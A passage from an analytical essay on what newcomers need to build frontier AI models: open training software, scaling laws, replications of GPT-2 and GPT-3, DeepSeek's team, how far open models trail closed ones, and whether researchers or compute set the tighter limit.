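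Hugging Face, a start-up, then made transformers easy to obtain. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes its free library, which let users download trained models and work with many versions of the design through the same commands. By 2021 the library offered thousands of trained models, according to *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021), a guide for social scientists. These researchers could take a trained model and train it a little further on their own examples.

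This let many more people apply AI, but it helped less with starting an AGI project, which needs to train its own large model from scratch. In 2019 the software for doing that was still awkward to use.

### Splitting a model across many chips

The main difficulty was memory. During training, a chip has to store each weight, its latest correction and some running averages, typically about 16 bytes per weight in all. A model with 8.3 billion weights therefore needs around 130 gigabytes, while the Nvidia chips that many laboratories used in 2019 held 32 gigabytes. The model had to be split across several chips working together.

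Google had released two tools for splitting a large model across processors, GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow. According to *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), both required a team to rewrite its model and rely on special software that was still under development. The team therefore needed people who understood both the neural network and the computing system it ran on, and fewer people have both skills than have either one.

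Shoeybi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Nvidia, did the same thing by adding a few lines to an ordinary PyTorch program. Their method depends on where they split the model. In one part of a transformer layer, the computer multiplies the input by a table of weights, A. It then applies a function that roughly keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and multiplies the result by a second table, B.

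If two chips share this work and each takes half the rows of A, each chip has only part of every sum. If the parts are 3 and −2, the full sum is 1, and the function leaves it at 1. But if each chip applies the function to its own part first, the results are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. To avoid this error, the chips would have to stop and exchange results before applying the function.

If each chip takes half the columns of A instead, it computes half of the sums in full, so it can apply the function on its own and multiply the results by the matching rows of B. The chips need to combine their results only once, at the end. The other main part of the layer can be split in a similar way, so the chips communicate just twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back.

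Shoeybi and colleagues used this method to train a model with 8.3 billion weights on 512 chips. Training ran at 76 per cent of the speed the chips would have reached if they had lost no time to communication. The researchers released their code, so later teams could split a transformer across chips without working out where to cut it.

Publication also spread a practical fix that another team might have taken months to find. Models similar to BERT, Google's transformer for reading text, got worse as they grew larger. Rearranging some of the steps within each layer fixed this. A team that didn't know about the fix could easily have concluded that larger models were a waste of money.

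When many chips train copies of one model on different examples, each chip normally stores everything. Microsoft's DeepSpeed saves memory by dividing the storage among the chips, each of which fetches what it lacks as needed. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced the technique, describes splitting the calculation itself as "harder for scientists to apply" and reports training models of up to 13 billion weights without doing so. *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) describes DeepSpeed as a drop-in replacement for a standard part of PyTorch. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) claims that users no longer had to rewrite their models by hand, even with trillions of weights.

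Toolmakers tend to describe their products as easy to use. Sid Black, who helped build a large model at the volunteer research group EleutherAI, was glad to have DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM but found them frustrating and time-consuming. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2, however, said a high-school student could do it with Megatron's code and enough money. That is surely an exaggeration, but he knew the work and thought the obstacle was money.

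### Calculating the size of a model

A developer with a fixed budget must decide how large to make a model and how much text to train it on. Before 2020, developers relied largely on judgement, and testing a guess at full size was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data or computing power grows. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the exact shape of the network made little difference. A team could therefore train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate the error of a much larger one.

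DeepMind refined the method in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. One version of its formula for the error is

L = E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team estimates the other quantities from smaller models. Training takes computing power *C* of roughly 6*ND*, and the lowest error for a given *C* comes when

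*N* grows in proportion to *C*^(β/(α+β)).

If α and β are about equal, model size and the amount of training text should both grow with the square root of compute. A developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes this balanced growth as established practice.

Publishing a formula can also spread a mistake. For the same hundredfold increase in computing power, the 2020 estimates called for a model almost 30 times larger, with only three or four times as much text. Several companies built oversized models before DeepMind published its correction. Experts at the leading laboratories had made this error, so a newcomer who followed them was no worse off than they were, and anyone who started after 2022 could avoid it by reading DeepMind's paper.

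### A logbook of a difficult run

Meta published the fullest account of what it was like to train a large model, its GPT-3-sized OPT-175B. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, took most of their settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and their method for choosing the starting weights from Megatron-LM, partly to reduce the risk of problems, but they still had many.

Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times, and the team estimated that they also caused more than 70 automatic restarts. At times the error also rose sharply when it should have been falling. The engineers then went back to a saved copy of the model and resumed training with smaller changes to the weights.

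They learned to choose the copy to restart from by watching two warning signs. The factor that the software used to keep very small numbers from being rounded to zero fell sharply when a run was in trouble. The strength of the signals in the network's last layer also mattered, because it needed to decline after the restart. They also tried a simpler training method, but progress stalled and they switched back.

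Meta also released the team's daily logbook. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta AI explained that the notes would help others build on the work and show how much human effort an unstable training run takes. In a later post, Meta AI said it hoped the notes would benefit "newcomers into the field".

At least some learners found Meta's logbook. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on the forum for fast.ai's free deep learning course, recommends it as 114 pages on months of round-the-clock work by nine people. The course's teacher had told students to keep a record of their own experiments. Free courses and textbooks taught many people to train small networks, but few students could practise on hundreds of chips, so the logbook was the closest most of them could get to watching that work.

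Reading about a training run is still a poor substitute for working on one. The reader learns that smaller corrections rescued this run, but not how to tell whether a rising error will soon come down on its own.

### What stayed unwritten

Even an unusually open team left a lot out. Zhang and colleagues used only parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They dropped some of the other parts because small-scale tests suggested that these made training unstable, and the rest because they "were otherwise deemed unsuitable". The paper doesn't explain how the team judged suitability, which is what someone preparing a different collection would most like to know. When Google's PaLM model did better than theirs, the team could only speculate that Google had used better and more varied data.

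Recovering from failed runs also still depended partly on intuition. *LLM-jp* (2024), a report from a Japanese project that trained a 13-billion-weight model, explains that researchers did not fully understand why the model's error sometimes rises sharply and had to deal with it through trial and error. Fortunately, the project was able to fix every case it met.

The same project shows why developers need judgement as well as formulas. Training normally makes progressively smaller corrections, so a team has to decide in advance how quickly to shrink them. The Japanese team had 270 billion tokens but planned for a trillion because it expected to get more. It then had to shrink the corrections quickly near the end of the text it had. With the free software, the team also had to either use a design based on GPT-2 or write an extra conversion program.

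Developers disclosed even less about some uses of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Companies use it to turn a program that continues text into a helpful assistant. The general method was public, but making it work also requires knowing which tasks to set, how to score the answers, and how to keep the model from earning high scores with bad answers. A newcomer that can afford the experiments can rediscover all this.

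### The turn to secrecy

OpenAI had been growing less open before GPT-4. In 2020 it published GPT-3's design and many of its settings, but kept the trained weights and the training software private. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gives almost no information about how OpenAI built the model. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the preparation of the data and the training method, citing competition and safety.

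Outsiders tried to work out what the GPT-4 report had left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) notes that the report omits nearly everything needed to understand the model's design. It applies the published scaling laws to one suggested size for GPT-4 and finds that such a model would have needed about 28 trillion tokens, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. It therefore speculates that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. Open research thus helped outsiders make a plausible guess about a closed model's design, but the guess had far too little detail to build one from.

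Bostrom's argument suggests that OpenAI's secrecy should have driven away some of its best researchers. The company may have lost some, but it could still recruit people as sought-after as Shazeer. Publication probably mattered less once researchers could make their names by working on a famous product. Researchers also had fewer open alternatives, because work on the most advanced models required the largest computers, and the companies that owned them were becoming more secretive.

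The huge pay offers of 2025 suggest that top researchers still had bargaining power. They may have been using more of it to get higher pay, which does much less than publishing to train their potential replacements.

Companies' incentives had also changed. Laboratories benefited from publishing each step when AI research brought them mostly prestige, but once the best model could bring in billions of dollars, publishing could help a competitor win customers. This explanation fits OpenAI's own reference to competition, although safety may also have been a real concern.

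Some developers of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were more open. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with a paper that described its reinforcement-learning method and some approaches that had failed. This gave outsiders part of the recipe that OpenAI had kept secret. A less established laboratory may have good reason to be open because it still needs to attract researchers and users, as OpenAI did in 2016.

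The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models trained in Barcelona, gives practical details that a newcomer could use to draw up a realistic schedule. The developers used free software from Nvidia and needed 36 days to train a model with 2 billion weights and 49 days for one with 7 billion. They expected a 40-billion-weight model to take about 215 days. Their computer cluster was new and not yet in regular service, which made faulty chips more likely, and after it opened to other users they had to queue for machines.

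But according to the report, teams have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions", and its example, Meta's, was almost three years old by then. Technical reports are tidied-up accounts that mostly describe what worked. Chinese companies still pay a lot to hire people who know a rival's training recipes, even though several of those rivals publish detailed reports, so the published reports presumably leave out some of the most valuable parts.

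## What replications of known models required

Papers and free software left some know-how unwritten, and replication is the most direct test of whether lacking it kept newcomers out. In a replication, a developer trains a new model from scratch to match the design and performance of a known one. Success proves that the developer could enter the field at that level, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer could have come up with the model in the first place.

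### Two students and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. This precaution could work only if outsiders found such a model hard to build. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had built one with no earlier experience of language modelling. Their two co-authors were Brown professors, one of them a specialist in language processing, so the students had expert advice available.

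OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, but it did not release the pages and gave few details of how it had cleaned them. The students rebuilt the collection from a public archive of Reddit posts. They took links with more than three upvotes and removed Wikipedia, pages in other languages, near-duplicates and very short pages, without knowing whether OpenAI had done the same. They tried several times to contact the researchers behind GPT-2 but could not reach them. For the training program they adapted Grover, a similar model whose makers had released their code, and left most of its settings unchanged.

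The training run used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free. The resulting model was about as good as GPT-2 at predicting text on most of the standard test collections. (The sample that Gokaslan and Cohen published is a fluent essay against recycling that ends up in favour of it.)

According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, the two students wanted to show that such work did not require an elite laboratory with plenty of money and PhDs. That gave them a reason to make it sound easy, but anyone could download their model, which is better evidence than their description of the effort. They also made the next attempt easier by sharing their text collection. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads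 of it a month.

Lacking unwritten know-how still slowed people down. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt that year on donated Google chips, describes many undocumented problems that its author had to solve by trial and error. At this scale, however, a persistent beginner with free hardware could learn by experiment what an insider would already have known.

### Who rebuilt GPT-3

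OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model has 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced who built comparable models over the next two years. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, so his findings describe the field before ChatGPT was released.

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned to predict the next piece of text, used all its weights on every piece, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about three times that many. He counted a model as a replication only if it had an identical design, started from random weights, and scored within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests.

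Cottier searched a database of machine-learning models and asked people in the field what he had missed. Thirteen models qualified by September 2022. He studied nine models in detail, seven of them GPT-3-like, including GPT-3 itself. The other two were PanGu-α, from a Chinese group that included Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer group EleutherAI. He included them because they looked like attempts that had fallen short. PanGu-α has more weights than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, and Cottier was 90 per cent confident that it was clearly worse.

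DeepMind was the first to outperform GPT-3. It finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, though it had begun work on large language models before the paper appeared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised about $34.5 million, trained a model similar in quality to GPT-3 around June 2021. Google took about 18 months to outperform GPT-3.

A successful explicit copy took longer. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, and about four months then passed between the end of training and the paper. Meta therefore started about 16 months after GPT-3, and most of the delay was the time a capable company took to decide that the model was worth copying.

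Whether Meta succeeded is also debatable. On the 14 tests that both teams reported, OPT-175B was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average, which is right at the limit Cottier had chosen, partly because Meta's team described the two models as comparable. When a reader questioned the verdict, Cottier replied that he should probably flag the doubt clearly, and that he had missed some important evidence while the report sat nearly finished. If OPT-175B does not count, nobody had explicitly replicated GPT-3 by the end of the study, even though several developers had built something better. Strict replication is therefore a poor way to count the organisations that could enter.

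Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, working alone or with a university or a state body. He found none that a university, a volunteer group or a very small firm had made alone. A collaboration led by the start-up Hugging Face released BLOOM in July 2022, and French research agencies paid about €3 million for its computing.

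He concluded that getting access to compute was the main obstacle to building such models, followed by getting people with the right engineering expertise. DeepMind and Google had both, but in his view they had lacked the conviction that bigger language models would be so useful. A former Google engineer told him that Google clearly had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

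### Eleven people and six million dollars

The table gives Cottier's estimates of what the original and the copy required. He thought each range had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
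| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of these numbers are rough. He counted team members from the papers' contribution lists, leaving out people who only studied bias or social effects, and generally allowed for an error of 50% in either direction. He estimated the total by multiplying the figure for the final run by about three, a factor based on one expert's opinion and his own intuition.

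The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips were up to six times as efficient. The smaller team also had less to work out because it could copy GPT-3's published settings and use Megatron-LM.

Cottier thought that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with a billion or more weights, including the skills to make training efficient and find faults. About 40 per cent of the team (15 to 60 per cent) would be engineers who built and ran the computing systems. Four people with six months' experience each would be enough, and none of them would have to be the kind of elite researcher who makes discoveries.

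He estimated that labour for an average project cost $1.7 million ($380,000 to $3.9 million) and that compute cost 16 times as much (3 to 81 times). The comparison leaves out the cost of finding and attracting the right people, so it doesn't show how scarce they were.

His estimates of delay are more informative, although they are guesses. He thought the lack of ready-made training software had delayed EleutherAI by two months (range one to six months) and Meta by two weeks (range one to six weeks). On those figures, Meta's better-staffed team solved the same problem about six weeks sooner, a difference that matters in a race but would not keep anyone out of the field.

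### Trading expertise for compute

Expert teams waste less compute, so a weaker team can make up for some of its inexperience by spending more. Cottier set this out in a simple formula:

budget = *Q* × *c* × *K* × *D* ÷ *U*

Here *Q* is the number of operations in the final run and *c* is the list price of each operation. For GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ operations on rented Nvidia chips, *Q* × *c* comes to about $820,000. The other three terms depend on the team:

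- *K* is total compute divided by the compute in the final run. It rises with every failed attempt.
- *D* is the share of the list price that the team pays. He assumed 0.3 for a team with its own machines.
- *U* is the share of the chips' top speed that the team achieves in practice.

Putting his example values into the formula gives these budgets:

| Team | *K* | *D* | *U* | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
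| Leading laboratory with its own machines | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four engineers, each with a year's experience | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them, renting | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

From this he concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $2 million of compute in total ($0.5–5 million). With about $10 million ($3–30 million), he thought four people with two years' collective full-time experience would have been enough. He gave a range of three to seven laboratories because he was more than 80 per cent confident about Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu at least a 10 per cent chance each.

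The size of GPT-3's training run and the price of chips are fairly solid. *U* also has some support, since EleutherAI reached 0.38 and Google reported about 0.5 for its PaLM model. The values of *K* for weaker teams are guesses, and so is the figure of four people, which he based largely on EleutherAI. He was 70 per cent confident that the overall picture was right to within a factor of two. The two intervals overlap, so $4 million might have been enough for four moderately experienced people, or it might have been enough only for one of the world's best laboratories.

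Owning machines accounts for part of the apparent effect of talent in this calculation. The budget rises almost ninefold from the top row of the table to the bottom. The discount *D* accounts for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about four for skill. If both teams rented at the same price, the skilled one would save about $6.5 million. That was a lot for a university but not for a large company, which could have made up for a shortage of experts by spending more.

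Cottier doubted that four such people could raise $10 million outside an industrial laboratory. He thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a Western government agency would give that much to an academic group within five years.

The target itself soon became easier to hit. With the values that DeepMind published in March 2022, its Chinchilla formula for a model with *N* weights and *D* training tokens (not the discount above) is

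error = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The predicted loss for GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 2.00. A model with only 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens reaches the same loss (1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17) with a third of the compute. Cottier put the final run at about $290,000 on a developer's own machines or $960,000 on rented ones. A smaller model also needs fewer chips working together, so it requires less of the engineering skill that had been scarce.

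He expected that at this price about 100 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if talent were no obstacle, then cut the forecast to 20 to allow for talent. That fivefold cut, which he made by intuition, is the closest thing in the study to an estimate of how much a shortage of experts reduces the number of entrants.

### The volunteers who reached 20 billion

EleutherAI began as an online group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3 and release the result. In January 2022 they finished GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights and took roughly 30 per cent of GPT-3's compute. It was clearly weaker than GPT-3. The group spent nothing of its own on computing because CoreWeave, a young cloud company, lent it machines to have them tested. Sid Black did most of the work, and Stella Biderman did the next largest share.

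This was a failed replication by Cottier's definition. A group can fall short because it lacks machines, and in that case its failure is weak evidence that people outside the large laboratories lacked the skill.

Black told Cottier that a lack of compute had held the team back more than a lack of talent. Cottier was 65 per cent confident that the team could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough compute, though he noted that people tend to underestimate such a job before they have done it. Biderman said that the team had already trained several smaller models and largely knew what it was doing, but that it had too little compute to test as much as it should have and "probably got a bit lucky".

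She also told him that the team had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to learn what it could. In biotechnology and weapons design, people had learned unwritten skills mainly by working side by side. The volunteers on this team had no money to hire the researchers, but apparently learned at least some of these skills by talking to them.

### DeepSeek and a recipe nobody had published

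In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released R1 and reported that it performed about as well as the full o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had no design to copy, so its task was harder than a replication in Cottier's sense.

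DeepSeek had built up to it through a series of published models. For the first, in January 2024, its researchers redid the scaling experiments because earlier papers disagreed. In May they introduced a design that used only 21 billion of its 236 billion weights on each token and compressed the data it stored about earlier text. Compared with their previous model, this cut training costs by 42.5 per cent and the memory needed for that data by 93.3 per cent.

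DeepSeek-V3 followed in December, with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active on each token. Its developers reported that they never had to go back to an earlier saved copy during training, unlike Meta's OPT team, which had done so repeatedly. For R1, they applied reinforcement learning to this model. A first version, trained without worked examples, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so they trained the model on some examples before the reinforcement learning.

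DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about ten times as much computation as GPT-3. The company's figure of about $6 million covered only the final training run. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put the true cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars. DeepSeek is a good counterexample to the claim that only people from the leading Western laboratories could do this work, though its entry was not cheap.

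Zegart and Johnston, writing for the Hoover Institution, used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Thirty-one of them had worked on all five. The catalogue listed employers or universities for 201 of the 223. Of those 201, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent some time at an American one, 31 of them for just a year. The American institutions are mostly universities and hospitals, with Google appearing once and OpenAI not appearing.

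Press reports had described the team as young and untested. Zegart and Johnston disagreed, pointing out that the median member of the 31-person group had 501 citations, compared with 338 for contributors to OpenAI's o1 report. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249. But citation counts are a weak guide to who can train a large model, and by February 2025 some of these citations were probably to DeepSeek's own papers.

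The data also look noisy. The catalogue connects DeepSeek's authors with Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel-cell company, which suggests it sometimes confuses people who share a name. Such errors would add false foreign connections, so the share who trained entirely in China may be higher than 55 per cent. They would also distort the citation counts. Not every author was a researcher, since the V3 paper lists 30 data annotators and 17 people who worked on business and compliance.

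In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged at 53.5 per cent, and the number who had worked on every paper was still 31. Ten of those 31 had never belonged to a foreign institution.

DeepSeek's stable core of about thirty people is close in size to the group of 25 behind GPT-3, which suggests that a serious project needs a few dozen very good people. But hardly any of DeepSeek's core team would have appeared on a Western recruiter's list of the top fifty. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some other Chinese companies had started work on large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took just six months to roughly match the best open models.

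### How far behind the followers are

Most of these newcomers release open-weight models, so the gap between the best open and closed models roughly shows how far followers trail. That gap has shrunk since the early days of GPT-4. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, an analysis of results on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 arrived only four months after the o1 preview, although it did not fully catch up.

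Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. It earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, dated May 2026, of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026. Epoch AI equates the 8-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The one-month increase is too small to show that followers are falling further behind.

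Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, open models trailed by about seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that factor applied to Epoch's shorter estimate, the real lag would be about eight months. The analysis also mentions that testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them in a degraded form, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

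A lag of only a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, in a snapshot from June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Kimi K3, the strongest open model of that summer, came closer. It ranked third on the same organisation's index, although its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had far fewer resources than the companies ahead of it, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

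All these lags measure the time between public releases, but leading laboratories may keep a model private for months. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine. A follower that appears to be four months behind could be considerably further behind the leader's unreleased models.

### Following a published target

Matching a known result is easier than finding it, because a follower knows that the result is possible, roughly how much compute it takes and which tests to aim at, and can therefore rule out many experiments before running them. Cottier estimated that publishing all of a model's settings saves a copier only about 8 per cent of the compute (1 to 20 per cent). Knowing that the whole approach works helps more, since that was what DeepMind and Google had been waiting for.

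He also guessed that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and its scaling laws secret, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a range of 1 to 18 months. If that is right, even this discovery did not depend on one irreplaceable team. But the likely discoverers were other leading laboratories, so the guess is not evidence about whether a newcomer could have done it.

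Some followers also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to try to extract how it worked. OpenAI told reporters in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, whose researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Interconnects argues that Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to have contributed more than a little, though this is an informed observer's judgement rather than a measurement.

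Distillation makes benchmark scores less reliable as evidence of a team's skill, because a model can learn from another model good answers that its own developers could not have taught it. It matters less for estimating how many projects can enter the field. A company cannot overtake the leaders by distilling their models, but if it gets within a few months of them, it has still entered the field, as long as they cannot cut off its access.

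No follower has taken the lead so far. According to Epoch AI, American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, combined. With a difference that large, the Chinese companies' failure to lead is weak evidence that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers lack the talent to do so.

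## Whether people or compute set the tighter limit

Cottier ranked access to compute above engineering talent as an obstacle to building models like GPT-3, and by 2018 OpenAI's founders were also more worried about compute than talent. But when researchers at Georgetown University asked several hundred AI researchers what limited their own work, respondents cited people more than compute.

### What researchers reported in 2022

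Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the survey in the summer of 2022 and published it the next year as *The Main Resource is the Human*. According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), the researchers collected email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in industry whose LinkedIn profiles listed an AI engineering job or a technical role at an AI start-up. They received 410 complete replies, two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones. If they wrote to everyone on both lists, the response rate was 1.3 per cent, or 1.7 per cent counting partial replies.

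| Question | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant project? | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if your budget doubled? | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of this drove AI progress in the past decade? | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that it will drive progress in the next decade? | 35% | 40% | 44% |

The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents were asked about any "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills", which almost every research project needs, but only about "large amounts of compute" and "unique data", which many projects can do without. The budget question is better because respondents had to choose, but its figure for people combines two answers, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers. Most academics also used machines that their institutions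 already owned, so they had good reason to spend new money on staff.

Respondents said their own projects owed the most to people, while the field's progress owed the most to compute. These answers are compatible, because a project can depend on the skill of the five people working on it even if another five thousand researchers would make little difference to the field.

Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. About 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, but 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason.

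These answers are now mainly of historical interest. CSET collected them months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents expected compute to matter less over the coming decade and better algorithms to matter more. The leading companies have since spent far more on compute, although that alone doesn't prove the respondents wrong.

Gelles and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which most experts thought unlimited compute would speed up progress by at least half, but nobody asked them about unlimited talent. In a more recent survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that adding compute and data to current models was unlikely to produce AGI, according to TechSpot. Someone who doubts that more compute is sufficient may still think that no project can start without a great deal of it.

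### Why studies of large models disagree

Few of CSET's respondents can have been training the largest models. Those in industry reported using no more chip-hours than the academics for their most compute-intensive project, which would be very surprising if many of them had worked on a model like GPT-3. Respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough, especially the academics among them. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress towards more general models, but they think this limit affects only a small minority of AI researchers.

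Musser, the 2023 report's lead author, argued in *The Hill* that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is reasonable advice for a government deciding how to support science, but anyone counting potential AGI projects is interested in the anomalous models.

Researchers also choose projects to suit the machines they have. One respondent wanted more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". If a professor builds a small model because they can't get the machines for a large one, their main problem may well be finding a good student to work on it.

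A shortage inside a project is also different from a barrier to starting one. By 2017 OpenAI had money and some machines but felt short of people, whereas EleutherAI's volunteers had the people but too few machines. A survey of existing projects tends to find problems like OpenAI's and miss groups that never got any chips. It also tends to miss groups that never started because they lacked talent, since everyone who answered was already working in AI.

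### How far one can replace the other

Economists treat this as a question about substitution, meaning how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Good researchers can save compute by choosing experiments carefully and learning from small ones. Plenty of compute can save researchers time by letting them try ten settings at once instead of working out which is best. But neither can fully replace the other, because someone has to think of the experiments and a computer has to run them.

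Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is the effective amount of research, *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is the amount of labour, and *γ* sets how much weight compute gets. The important quantity is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, compute and labour are fairly good substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the whole project. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).)

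Suppose an established laboratory has one unit of compute and one of labour, with *γ* at one half, so that it does one unit of research. A newcomer has a quarter of the researchers. If *σ* is 2, then *ρ* is one half, and the newcomer can match the laboratory only if

0.5 × √K + 0.5 × √0.25 = 1

This makes √K equal to 1.5, so the newcomer needs 2.25 times as much compute. The table shows this multiple for other values of *σ*, and how much more research the established laboratory could do with ten times the labour and no extra compute.

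| Elasticity *σ* | Compute a newcomer needs with a quarter of the researchers | Research with ten times the labour and the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 times as much | 4.3 times as much |
| 1 | 4 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | 1.8 times as much |

In the last row, the newcomer could do no more than half as much research as the laboratory, however many chips it bought. The example gives researchers and compute equal weight, so the same results hold when compute is the scarce input. A laboratory with a quarter of the compute could make up for it with 2.25 times as many researchers if *σ* is 2, but no number of researchers would be enough if *σ* is 0.5.

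Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to minimise its research costs will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If *σ* is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute should raise compute per employee by about 2 per cent.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute lowered the estimate to −0.10. The formula does not allow a value below zero, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

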